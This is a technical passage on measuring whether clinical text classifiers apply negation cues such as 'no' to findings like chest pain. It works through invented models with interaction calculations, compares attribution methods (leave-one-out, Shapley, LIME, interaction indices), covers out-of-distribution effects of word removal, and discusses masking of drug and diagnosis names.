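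The table gives invented log-odds for two models, with the matching probabilities in brackets.

| Version of the note | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 (0.12) | −2.0 (0.12) |
| "Chest pain" alone | 0.5 (0.62) | 0.5 (0.62) |
| "No" alone | −2.1 (0.11) | −3.5 (0.03) |
| "No chest pain" | −2.6 (0.07) | −1.0 (0.27) |

For Model A,

*I* = −2.6 − 0.5 − (−2.1) + (−2.0) = −3.0.

In Model A, "no" by itself lowers the log-odds by only 0.1. "Chest pain" raises them by 2.5 without "no" and lowers them by 0.5 with it, so the interaction is −3.0. Model A therefore treats the denial as evidence against the syndrome. An interaction of −2.5 would have exactly cancelled the effect of "chest pain", and the model would have scored the note as if it contained only "no". An interaction of −1.0 would have meant that "no" weakened the effect of "chest pain" without cancelling it.

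For Model B,

*I* = −1.0 − 0.5 − (−3.5) + (−2.0) = 0.

In Model B, "chest pain" adds 2.5 to the log-odds and "no" subtracts 1.5, whether or not the other appears in the note. "No" therefore lowers the predicted probability even when it doesn't negate "chest pain". Yet deleting "no" from "no chest pain" raises the log-odds by 1.5, and the probability from 0.27 to 0.62. An experimenter who ran only that deletion would see the expected rise and wrongly conclude that Model B handles negation.

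Model B also gives the man who denies chest pain a higher risk than the man whose note doesn't mention it, 0.27 against 0.12. This isn't decisive evidence that the model misreads "no", because doctors ask about chest pain when they suspect heart trouble, and a model may legitimately learn this. The interaction is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how these two risks compare.

The estimates so far for the 58-year-old man don't show whether "no" changes the effect of "chest pain", because they don't include a version with "no" alone. They were 0.20 for "No chest pain.", 0.45 for "Chest pain." and 0.30 for the silent note, or −1.39, −0.20 and −0.85 in log-odds. If "no" alone left the estimate at 0.30, the interaction would be −1.19. If it lowered the estimate to 0.12, the interaction would be about zero. The 25-point shift from deleting "No" is compatible with either.

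The missing version is awkward to write, because doctors don't end notes with a bare "No." We can instead fill the gap with an irrelevant finding and score "Chest pain.", "No chest pain.", "Itchy scalp." and "No itchy scalp." The interaction is then the effect of "no" on the chest pain score minus its effect on the itchy scalp score. In Model B, "no" would lower both scores by 1.5, so the interaction would again be zero. A doctor might write any of these four sentences, but the calculation now assumes that an itchy scalp is unrelated to the heart.

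The version with neither "no" nor "chest pain" also has to be scored, because its score may not be neutral. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a classifier trained to judge whether a study's methods were rigorous. Given text consisting only of padding, the classifier returned a probability of 11.7%.

### How the scale can create an interaction

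Model B has no interaction in log-odds, but in probabilities the same four outputs give

0.269 − 0.622 − 0.029 + 0.119 ≈ −0.26.

The sigmoid alone makes "no" appear to reduce the effect of "chest pain" by 26 percentage points when the effect is measured in probabilities. Adding 2.5 to the log-odds raises the probability by 50 points from 0.12, where the curve soon becomes steep, but by only 24 points from 0.03, where the curve is nearly flat. "No" lowers Model B's starting probability to the flat part of the curve, so "chest pain" appears to have less effect. Any other reassuring word, such as "athlete", would produce the same apparent reduction if it lowered the log-odds by as much.

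Log-odds are the better default scale for deciding whether a model attaches "no" to a finding. The experimenter should choose them before seeing the results, since a choice made afterwards could create or remove the interaction. Probability can be the right scale for other purposes. For example, a hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted probability below 5% cares how far that probability moves, whatever the cause.

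In Model A, "chest pain" raises the output by 2.5 in log-odds (50 percentage points in probability) when "no" is absent, and lowers it by 0.5 (4 points) when "no" is present. The sigmoid can't cause this reversal, because a change of scale that keeps the outputs in the same order can't turn a rise into a fall. If "chest pain" still raised the output after "no", but by less, the sigmoid could account for the difference.

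The margin has a different weakness, because the closest competing diagnosis may change between versions of the note. In this invented example, each word adds a fixed amount to each diagnosis's score, so the words don't interact in the score of any single diagnosis.

| Version | Acute coronary syndrome | Gastroenteritis | Pulmonary embolism | Margin of acute coronary syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
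| Neither | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| "Chest pain" alone | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "No" alone | 0 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| "No chest pain" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margins nevertheless give an interaction of 1 − 2 + 3 − 1 = +1. This is because the rival changes: it is pulmonary embolism in the version with "chest pain" alone and gastroenteritis in the other three. If the rival were gastroenteritis in all four, the margins would be −1, 3, −3 and 1, and the interaction would be zero. Saving every candidate's score and repeating the calculation with one fixed rival avoids this problem.

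### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Most explanation software gives each word a single score, often shown as a coloured highlight, and doesn't report interactions between words. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) sorts explanation methods by how they arrive at that score. The three ways that matter here are removing each word individually, calculating Shapley values, and fitting an additive model.

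Leave-one-out, the simplest method, removes a word or phrase from the full text and subtracts the new log-odds from the original. For Model A, removing "chest pain" from "no chest pain" changes the log-odds from −2.6 to −2.1, so "chest pain" scores −0.5. Removing "no" instead changes them to 0.5, so "no" scores −3.1.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For text, the method adds words one at a time, credits each with the change it causes in the model's output, and averages that credit over every possible order. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, use a film review to explain why averaging is needed: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Scored on its own, "not" would get about zero because it is neither positive nor negative, although it matters a great deal to the sentence's meaning.

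With two units there are only two orders. In Model A:

- If "chest pain" arrives first, it adds 2.5 (from −2.0 to 0.5), and "no" then adds −3.1 (from 0.5 to −2.6).
- If "no" arrives first, it adds −0.1 (from −2.0 to −2.1), and "chest pain" then adds −0.5 (from −2.1 to −2.6).

The Shapley value of "chest pain" is therefore (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = +1.0, and that of "no" is (−3.1 − 0.1)/2 = −1.6. The two values must add up to the difference between including the full phrase and including neither word, which is −0.6. Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to that difference, and here they add up to −3.6.

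For the same model and the same note, leave-one-out gives "chest pain" a score of −0.5, while the Shapley value is +1.0. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "chest pain" only when "no" is present. The Shapley value averages that effect equally with the effect when "no" is absent, a situation this note doesn't describe.

Unlike Model B, Model A applies "no" to "chest pain". Shapley-based software would still highlight "chest pain" in Model A as raising the risk of a patient who has denied it, and a clinician reading the note could reasonably take this as proof that the model had ignored the "no". Model B's Shapley values are +2.5 for "chest pain" and −1.5 for "no", so its highlights would have the same two colours, and a reader could not tell from them which model connects the words.

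Comparing the methods helps because, with two units, a unit's leave-one-out score minus its Shapley value is always half the interaction. For "chest pain" in Model A, the difference is −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5, which is half of −3.0. In Model B, the two methods agree because there is no interaction.

The extreme case is the exclusive-or function, which *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses as a test. Its output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. When both are on, each feature's Shapley value is zero, as it would be if the model ignored both features. The interaction, however, is −2 if the high output is 1 and the low output is 0.

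Established methods for scoring tokens also disagree on real medical text. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text* compared two of them on 200 texts containing 80,901 tokens. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, used a shortcut that scores tokens in groups. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank text to the real one. To check the scores, the study masked the tokens in order of importance and measured how far the classifier's probability moved. The two methods did almost equally well, at 0.222 and 0.225, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.367. Two methods can therefore do well on this check and still give a particular "no" quite different scores. The study also had GPT-4o choose which tokens to mask and calculate the scores itself. The result was only 0.025 to 0.029, so there is little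 reason to use a chatbot for the calculation.

### What LIME does with the phrase

LIME is a popular method that fits a simple additive model to a complicated one. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, it makes 5,000 copies of the document by default, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the complicated model on every copy. It then fits a linear equation that predicts the model's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies with fewer deletions. Each word's score is its coefficient in this equation.

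The equation has a term for "no" and a term for "chest pain" but none for the two together, so the existing terms absorb Model A's interaction of −3.0. Mardaoui and Garreau derive a formula for a model that responds only when several words are present together. For two words in a long document, with all copies weighted about equally, the formula gives each word half of the joint effect. In Model A, "chest pain" therefore gets 2.5 − 1.5 = +1.0 and "no" gets −0.1 − 1.5 = −1.6, the same as the Shapley values.

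The bandwidth setting controls how strongly LIME favours copies with few deletions. Lowering it concentrates the fit on nearly complete copies, where "no" is usually still present when "chest pain" is missing. The coefficients then approach the leave-one-out scores, and "chest pain" falls from +1.0 towards −0.5. At the default bandwidth, the same formulas give "chest pain" about +0.6 and "no" about −2.0 in a long note. The sign of LIME's coefficient for "chest pain" in Model A therefore depends on a setting unrelated to medicine. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the score for the word "came" in one of their documents was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

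These figures apply only if LIME works with log-odds and treats "chest pain" as one word. By default, it scores "chest" and "pain" separately and fits probabilities, so the curvature that produced the false interaction in Model B also affects its coefficients. It also deletes every copy of a word at once. In "No chest pain. No fever. No cough." it would remove all three negations and give "No" a single score, which can't be attributed to chest pain alone. An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by marking each cue and each finding as a separate unit by hand, but a linear fit will still have no term for their joint effect.

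### Interaction indices and phrase scores

An interaction index measures the joint effect directly. If only "no" and "chest pain" can be removed and the rest of the note stays fixed, the index equals the two-by-two result, which is −3.0 for Model A and 0 for Model B. If other words can be removed too, the result may change, because "no" and "chest pain" may interact differently in a note without "sweating". An index then averages the two-by-two result over many versions of the rest of the note, and the published indices weight those versions differently.

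Dhamdhere and colleagues compare their Shapley-Taylor index with the older Shapley interaction index on a model in which three features have a joint effect *c* in addition to their separate effects. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs *c*/3, which adds up to *c*. The older index gives each pair *c*/2, which adds up to 1.5*c*. A test of negation could easily involve such a joint effect, since "no", "chest" and "pain" are three words. If the joint effect were −3.0, the pair "no" and "pain" would get −1.0 from the Shapley-Taylor index and −1.5 from the older one. Treating "chest pain" as a single unit removes the discrepancy.

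The older Shapley interaction index can also miss an interaction. Suppose a model raises an alarm if at least two of three symptoms are present. No symptom can raise the alarm alone, yet the index is zero for every pair, because a pair's positive joint effect when the third symptom is absent cancels its negative joint effect when the third is present. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair a value of one third.

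The differences between the indices may be smaller on ordinary text. *Faith-Shap* (2022), which proposes a further index, applies several of them to a film review that ends with the words "blown away". The pair "blown" and "away" scores 0.293 on the new index, 0.345 on Shapley-Taylor and 0.318 on the Shapley interaction index. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues propose, applies integrated gradients twice to measure how one word changes the importance of another. Its highest score on this review, 4.759, was for a pair of full stops.

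A phrase-level score measures the effect of the whole phrase. For "no chest pain", it is *f*(both) − *f*(neither), which is −0.6 in Model A and +1.0 in Model B. *Joint Shapley values* (2021) averages such effects over different contexts. In the review "aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the set "be, disappointed" has a negative value, which becomes positive when "won't" is added. A model that handles negation should show this change of sign, but the positive value alone would be weak evidence, because "won't" has a positive value by itself. The values for this review are all smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, because the method divides the prediction among a very large number of possible sets.

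*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) combines the two ideas. It divides a sentence into progressively smaller spans, using the Shapley interaction index to decide where to cut, and scores each span. To save computation, it considers only a few neighbouring spans as context, on the assumption that words interact mostly with their neighbours. This suits "no chest pain" but is riskier for "No cough, fever, rash or chest pain", where other findings separate "No" from "chest pain". Since the two halves of a cut are always adjacent, the method would measure the interaction between "chest pain" and a span like "No cough, fever, rash or", never between "chest pain" and "No" alone.

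The table collects the results for the two invented models, all in log-odds.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | chest pain −0.5, no −3.1 | chest pain +2.5, no −1.5 |
| Shapley value | chest pain +1.0, no −1.6 | chest pain +2.5, no −1.5 |
| LIME, long note, default bandwidth | chest pain about +0.6, no about −2.0 | chest pain +2.5, no −1.5 |
| Whole phrase | −0.6 | +1.0 |
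| Interaction | −3.0 | 0 |

To test whether "no" changes the effect of "chest pain", the experimenter should report the interaction, which four runs of the model are enough to calculate. The elaborate indices are useful when the experimenter doesn't know in advance which words to pair. Liao and colleagues searched patient cases in this way. In their set of synthetic patients, reviewers judged 11 interactions invalid. Scoring findings one at a time would have found none of these, although all 11 had been selected for review by the search for interactions.

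### Interactions that have nothing to do with negation

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negation word and the word it modifies, and that a network without a detectable interaction like this needs fixing. Their convolutional network, trained on film reviews, has such an interaction between "won't" and "disappointed", which accounts for 0.778 of the total change in the prediction. Janizek and colleagues tested "this movie was not bad" on two models. DistilBERT, a small encoder, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The interaction scores help to explain why only DistilBERT classified the sentence correctly.

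An interaction between words doesn't prove negation, because words can interact for other reasons. In the film-review network of Dhamdhere and colleagues, "A" and "crisp" had an interaction of 0.48, apparently because praise counted for more at the start of a review. Another interaction, of −0.545, seems to have arisen because the network gave less weight to praise in a sentence written in the third person. Both are large enough for a careless reader to mistake for the effect of "not". Janizek and colleagues describe saturation, in which a second or third negative adjective adds less than the first because the model's prediction is already strongly negative. Chest pain, sweating and nausea could interact in the same way in a diagnostic model, and those interactions would reflect overlap between the symptoms.

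Function words can also have stronger interactions than the negation word. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) gives the estimated Shapley interaction index for every pair of words in "you might not buy the ideas", which a BERT model classed as negative. The index is −0.036 for "not" and "buy", but −0.052 for "might" and "the" and −0.045 for "buy" and "the", so the interaction between "not" and "buy" is unremarkable for that sentence. A clinical test needs a similar comparison, such as the interaction of "chest pain" with a neutral word, using "This chest pain" or "His chest pain" in place of "No chest pain".

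The reordering test from the choice of edits adds evidence that the interaction alone does not provide. It compares "Chest pain. No fever." with "Fever. No chest pain.", which contain the same words. A model that only registers "no" and "chest pain" somewhere in the note can have a large interaction and still fail this test.

Testing several findings makes the prediction stricter. If "no" reverses or cancels the finding that follows, the interaction should have the opposite sign to the finding's own effect. Chest pain raises the risk of acute coronary syndrome, so its interaction with "no" should be negative. Pain that a doctor can reproduce by pressing on the chest wall makes a heart cause less likely, so its interaction should be positive. The interaction for an itchy scalp should be about zero. A model that had learned to lower its risk estimate for any symptom after "no" might pass the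 test for chest pain, but it would fail for chest-wall tenderness. The test also needs to include "denies", "without" and "negative for" alongside "no", since a model may have memorised "no chest pain" as a fixed expression.

The comparison has to be repeated on many notes, because an interaction in one note could be an accident of its wording. If irrelevant rewording typically shifts each of the four outputs by 0.3 in log-odds, and the shifts are independent, the interaction will typically shift by 0.6, so a result of −0.5 in a single note could come from wording alone. Averaging over many notes reduces this noise. Suppose 100 notes give a mean interaction of −1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√100 = 0.15, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to −0.9, which excludes zero.

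That calculation treats the 100 notes as independent. If they come from 20 patients, or from one template with the names changed, the true uncertainty is larger, and the experimenter should compute the interval by resampling whole patients or whole templates. The mean also doesn't show how the interaction varies between notes. A mean of −1.2 could come from −1.2 in every note, or from −3.0 in 40 notes and 0 in the other 60, perhaps because the model recognises "no" but not "denies". Plotting the interaction separately for each cue and each finding would distinguish these cases.

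## When the edited note no longer resembles real text

Averaging over many notes reduces random noise, but it can't remove an error that the edit causes in every note. No doctor writes "[blank] chest pain", so the real notes used to train a model may contain nothing like it. The model still returns an estimate, and part of the change in that estimate may come from how odd the text is. Researchers call text unlike a model's training data out-of-distribution.

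### Predictions for a word the model never learned

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a small task. Someone trains BERT on a dictionary that lists single words as positive or negative, then wants to know how much the word "awful" matters to its classification. They replace "awful" with the mask token, the placeholder for hidden words in BERT's original training, and compare the two predictions. The input is now just a mask token, as it would be for any other word. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so nothing in it determines what the model should predict for one. That prediction depends largely on the model's design, its training settings and the random numbers it started from.

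A negation test can fail in the same way. Suppose a hospital trains its model twice on the same notes with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Both copies estimate a risk of 0.20 for "No chest pain." and 0.45 for "Chest pain.", but for "[blank] chest pain." one gives 0.15 and the other 0.35. Masking "No" lowers the estimated risk in the first copy and raises it in the second, although the copies agree on both real sentences.

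Hase and colleagues accept that such a shift is real. They argue that in a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused it, whereas earlier researchers had objected that nobody can tell whether the cause was the lost information or the unfamiliar text. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to use a word as evidence, and the random seed is not part of what it learned. On this view, 0.15 and 0.35 correctly describe how the two copies treat a blank, but they are poor evidence of how either copy treats "No".

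### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five methods of removal, which the table applies to "No chest pain."

| Method | What happens to "No" |
|---|---|
| Mask token | The mask token takes its place |
| Attention mask | It stays in the text, but the other tokens can't draw information from it |
| Slicing out | It disappears, and the later tokens move up one place |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros replaces its usual vector |
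| Averaging | A second model fills the gap with several likely words, and the experimenter averages the predictions |

They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds on each of two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. The mask token and the attention mask did best. On film reviews, the zero vector reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did, and slicing tokens out reduced RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did. Averaging was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method and took over ten times as long.

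These results are only a rough guide for a negation test. With 80% of the tokens missing, the second model must generate most of the sentence, which may be why averaging did so badly. Averaging could do better with a single gap. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure here, because removing random words should usually leave the right answer unchanged, while removing "No" should change the estimate. The method that changes the model's output least therefore isn't necessarily the best.

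The methods also leave the note with different meanings. With the attention mask, the model can use "chest pain", and only a jump in the position numbers indicates that a word is missing. Its estimate should therefore be close to the 0.45 for "Chest pain." The mask token and averaging leave it uncertain whether the patient has chest pain, so they should give a lower estimate. Getting 0.43 from the attention mask and 0.24 from the mask token would not be evidence that either method was faulty. The useful comparisons are between the attention mask and slicing out, and between the mask token and averaging.

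### Removal methods in generative models

Generative models learn by predicting the next token, and many are trained without a mask token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested several removal methods on film reviews with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small generative model. They counted an edited review as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. For a version fine-tuned on the task, fewer than 3% of the edited reviews met that criterion, whatever the method.

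For the general instruction-following version, mask tokens pushed 93% to 99% of the reviews past the cutoff. Blocking attention pushed 63% to 81% past it, and erasing the words 20% to 81%, depending on how the experimenters chose the words. When a second model filled the gaps with fluent text, only 1% to 11% were past the cutoff. The experimenters changed 10% to 50% of each review, so a single blank in a long note would probably look less strange.

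These figures are still hard to reconcile with the assumption in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that replacing words with a mask token introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the chosen tokens, because deleting them would change the positions of the others and require retokenising the text. That is a sound practical reason, but the Gemma results suggest that the input can still be unfamiliar to the model.

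The drawback of filling the gap with fluent text is that the new words add new content. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) limits this by having a language model rewrite only the masked words and keep the rest verbatim. Half of the rewrites are meant to preserve the classifier's answer, and the other half are meant to push it towards a different one. "No chest pain." might become "Denies chest pain." in the first half and "Severe chest pain." in the second, which changes the severity as well as the polarity. An experimenter who wants to change only the polarity would do better to write "Chest pain." by hand.

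Mihaila and colleagues report that their scores match the words people marked as important better than LIME's do. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.510 and their method 0.681 on a ranking measure where chance is 0.5. The test used 150 short texts, none of them clinical, all of which the BERT classifiers had labelled correctly. Agreement with people is also weak evidence that a model connects "no" to "chest pain". A person would mark both as important, but both would also count as important in an accurate explanation of Model B, the invented model that adds their effects separately and never connects the words.

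### How a blank can create an interaction

Blanks can also push predictions consistently in one direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows this with a brain scan classifier. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the image moved its predictions towards "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. If a diagnostic model reacted to blanks in a note the same way, masking "No" could lower the risk estimate or hide a real rise.

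The two-by-two comparison gives some protection. If the experimenter makes the four versions by masking, the full sentence has no blanks, two versions have one, and the version with neither "no" nor "chest pain" has two. When every blank adds the same amount *δ* to the log-odds, the contributions to the interaction cancel:

0 − *δ* − *δ* + 2*δ* = 0.

But a model's log-odds may shift by *δ* with the first blank and hardly change with the second. The blanks then contribute 0 − *δ* − *δ* + *δ* = −*δ* to the interaction. If the first blank raises Model B's log-odds by 1.0, its measured interaction changes from 0 to −1.0, and "no" seems to weaken the effect of "chest pain" even though it doesn't.

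Masking one irrelevant word in all four versions would remove this particular error, because every version would then contain at least one blank. Going back to the four natural sentences about chest pain and an itchy scalp is simpler, because they contain no blanks.

### Training on notes with missing words

Hase and colleagues address this by adding incomplete texts to the training data. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points on average. It made models up to 22.9 points more robust to missing tokens and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

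Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did something similar with RoBERTa. They masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. They reported no loss of accuracy on intact text across 16 datasets, two of which come from hospital records. When every token was masked, an ordinarily trained model did worse than always picking the most common answer, while the model trained with masks matched it. Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked texts were in-distribution by comparing the model's internal values on masked and reference texts. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently, though Madsen and colleagues caution that no such test can prove that a text is in-distribution.

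Adding edited notes to the training data distorts a negation test because the edited copies keep their original labels. In the invented emergency department, 120 of the 1,000 patients with "chest pain" in their notes had acute coronary syndrome, compared with 15 of the 1,000 with "no chest pain". If the developers add a copy of each denial with "no" removed, the model trains on 2,000 notes containing "chest pain", of which 135 are labeled as having the syndrome. It therefore learns a risk of 6.75% for "chest pain" instead of 12%. Deleting "no" from a denial should raise the predicted risk from 1.5% to 12%, but now raises it only to 6.75%, half the correct increase. The test would then measure an insensitivity to "no" that the added notes themselves caused.

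A mask token does less damage, because the copies contain "[blank] chest pain" and can't be confused with real reports of pain. If the blank hides "no" half the time, the correct risk is 6.75%. The model may still learn to rely less on "no" if the word is often missing in training, because it then has to predict from the other words.

Retraining also produces a different model, so a hospital that wants to know whether its current model handles "no chest pain" learns little from testing the new one. Madsen and colleagues make this objection to an older method, which removes the supposedly important words and retrains. They intend their own procedure for models that developers will deploy. Hase and colleagues found a large difference between ordinary and retrained models on a set of yes/no questions. They used a random search to find the most important words, and removing those words lowered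 confidence by 55.8 points in the ordinary models and 31.6 points in the retrained ones.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs with a linear formula, which they tested on medical scans, tables and exam questions. They fit the formula so that the corrected prediction for an edited input matches the model's prediction for the intact one. This makes sense when the edit removes something irrelevant, but when the edit turns "No chest pain." into "Chest pain.", the formula is fitted to the prediction for a patient without pain. The same formula applies to every input, so it can't be fitted to ignore "no" in particular, but it could shrink the change in prediction that the test measures.

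### Broken notes in a clinical model

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) examined these problems in clinical text in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder, on 467 discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the median. They then used LIME to explain the predictions.

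LIME's ten top-ranked words were deleted one by one from each of 20 summaries. The first one or two deletions usually lowered the model's confidence sharply, and after three or four it changed little. Deleting random words lowered confidence more gradually. Both sets of deletions damage the text, so the sharp fall must come at least partly from the particular words LIME ranked highest.

They also invented a note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain, breathlessness and blood tests that suggest heart damage, and used LIME to make 500 versions with random words removed. For 86 of them, the model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75. One of these began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" and scored 0.778. Some had only ten tokens left. Miok and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw in explanations that rely on such edits.

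The demonstration shows that a clinical model can be confident about badly broken text, but it can't show that the confidence is wrong, because there is no score for the intact note. If the intact note scored 0.95, most of the deletions lowered the score, as one might expect, but if it scored 0.50, at least 86 versions scored higher, which would be much stranger. The version that scored 0.778 still mentions diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin (a heart drug), and a person might also guess a long stay from those words. The intact note was itself unusual for a model trained on kidney-stone patients. It also contains no denied finding, so the result can't show how the model handles negation, and a single note can't establish how often the problem occurs in others.

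### How stopword filtering hides "no"

Miok and colleagues counted which words appeared most often among LIME's ten top-ranked words for each of the 20 summaries. "No" was among them, along with "and", "Your" and underscores. They then removed stopwords, common words that text software treats as carrying little meaning. The most frequent words now included "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera), which they considered more plausible signs of clinical reasoning. They warn that filtering may discard expressions that have meaning only in context.

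Negation is such an expression. For Model A, the invented model that applies "no" to "chest pain", LIME gave about +0.6 to "chest pain" and −2.0 to "no". Filtering leaves only the +0.6, so the explanation shows chest pain raising the risk of a patient who has none. Model B and a model that ignored "no" completely would also keep a positive score for "chest pain", so without the score for "no", a reader can't begin to tell the three models apart.

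The unfiltered chart isn't enough either, because LIME gives "no" a single score for every denial in the summary. Miok and colleagues suggest detecting longer expressions and medical terms before removing stopwords. For negation, the detector has to join the cue to the finding, because a list of medical terms would keep "chest pain" but lose the "no". If the developers remove stopwords before the text reaches the model, "no chest pain" and "chest pain" become the same input, and no test could find a difference.

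### Controls and the failures they detect

An experimenter can first delete an irrelevant phrase of the same length to check whether the model reacts to any missing text. If the man's note also said "Left-handed.", deleting that should hardly change the estimate. To match the single word "No", the experimenter could delete "and" from "sweating and nauseated". Deleting "No" moved the log-odds by 1.19, so if deleting irrelevant words typically moved them by 1.0, little of the change could be attributed to negation. Madsen and colleagues similarly use random masking as a baseline, but random words may include important ones, so choosing the words by hand gives a cleaner comparison. One irrelevant phrase is not enough, because the model might react to left-handedness itself.

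That control wouldn't catch a model that is sensitive to the exact wording of the chest pain sentence. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning, for instance to "Chest pain is absent", would catch it. The estimate should barely move, so a large change would show that the model is reacting to the wording.

Repeating the test with several removal methods detects artefacts of a particular placeholder. Using the attention mask should give roughly the same result as slicing out, and using the mask token should give roughly the same result as averaging. If only the mask token produces an effect, the token itself is probably causing it. Agreement between the methods is reassuring but not conclusive, because they may share a fault.

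Retraining the model with several random seeds shows whether a result depends on chance. Hase and colleagues used ten seeds and Madsen and colleagues used five. If all the copies give matching outputs for "Chest pain." and "No chest pain." but different outputs for "[blank] chest pain.", the experimenter should drop the blanked version and keep the real sentences. Someone who has only a finished model can't do this, so their conclusions apply only to that copy. A hospital still needs results for the copy it uses, even if other seeds would have produced a better model.

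Natural minimal pairs come last because they are the hardest to obtain. Each pair consists of two texts, both written as ordinary notes, that differ only in whether chest pain is present. Neither text has a gap or a placeholder, so the pairs can be used to detect a failure common to all the artificial edits. Two real notes rarely match this closely, because a doctor who records chest pain usually also records when it began and what it feels like. The experimenter may have to use short passages or ask clinicians to write the pairs. If the edited notes show a strong effect of "no" and well-matched natural pairs show none, the test on edited notes has probably measured the model's reaction to the editing.

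## Masking drug names and diagnostic terms

The edits so far changed only a negation cue or a finding, but the rest of the note can be enough to identify the diagnosis. It may name the disease, or a drug that doctors prescribe for little else, and a model that relies on that name needs little information from the patient's symptoms. Masking these terms shows how much the model depends on them. It can also reveal an effect of "no" that was previously too small to detect.

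### How a drug name hides the effect of "no"

Add one sentence to the man's note:

> 58-year-old man, sweating and nauseated. No chest pain. Started on nitroglycerin.

Doctors give nitroglycerin mainly for pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. Whoever prescribed it probably already suspected heart trouble, so the drug name reveals part of the doctor's conclusion. Suppose the name adds 5.4 to the log-odds of acute coronary syndrome in Model A, the invented model that applies "no" to "chest pain", multiplying the odds by about 220. Model C, a third invented model, gives the same estimates as Model A only when the note doesn't mention the drug.

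| Model and note | "No chest pain." | "Chest pain." | Shift in log-odds | Shift in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no drug | −2.6 (0.07) | 0.5 (0.62) | 3.1 | 0.55 |
| Model A, nitroglycerin | 2.8 (0.94) | 5.9 (0.997) | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| Model C, nitroglycerin | 2.8 (0.94) | 3.0 (0.95) | 0.2 | 0.01 |

In Model A, deleting "No" raises the log-odds by 3.1 whether or not the note mentions nitroglycerin. The probability rises by 55 points without the drug name but by only 5 with it, because it starts at 0.94, already close to the ceiling. Counting any shift below 10 points as a failure would therefore fail both models on the note with nitroglycerin, although only Model C neglects negation there. If the software also rounds 0.997 to 1.00, the experimenter cannot recover the log-odds.

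Scoring the note without any sentence about chest pain distinguishes two possible causes of Model C's 0.2 shift. If that version scores 2.9, the model doesn't use chest pain when the drug name is present. If it scores 0.4, any mention of chest pain raises the estimate by about 2.5, and the model treats a denial almost exactly like a complaint. The second fault is more dangerous because it would raise the estimated risk for patients who have said they feel no pain.

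Some shrinkage would be reasonable with nitroglycerin because it relieves chest pain. "No chest pain" in a note that mentions the drug may mean that the pain has gone since the first dose, which is much less reassuring than never having had any. Still, a fall from 3.1 to 0.2 is hard to defend. Testing with a drug such as clopidogrel, which prevents clots but doesn't relieve pain, avoids most of this ambiguity.

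Removing the drug name from the note brings both models back to a shift of 3.1. This shows that Model C can apply "no" to "chest pain", but not that it does so in practice, because notes written after treatment has begun are full of drug names. A hospital therefore needs the results both with and without the drug name.

### Names that give the answer away

Developers may also want to mask diagnostic terms because a model could have learned to rely on the name of the disease. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* is a protocol for a model meant to find undiagnosed people with an inherited condition that makes the joints too flexible. Because these people have no diagnosis yet, their charts won't contain the name. The researchers plan to mask "hEDS", "EDS", "hypermobility" and related terms and run the model again. If the share of flagged patients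 who have the syndrome falls by more than 10 percentage points at the same sensitivity, they will retrain the model on masked text and use that version.

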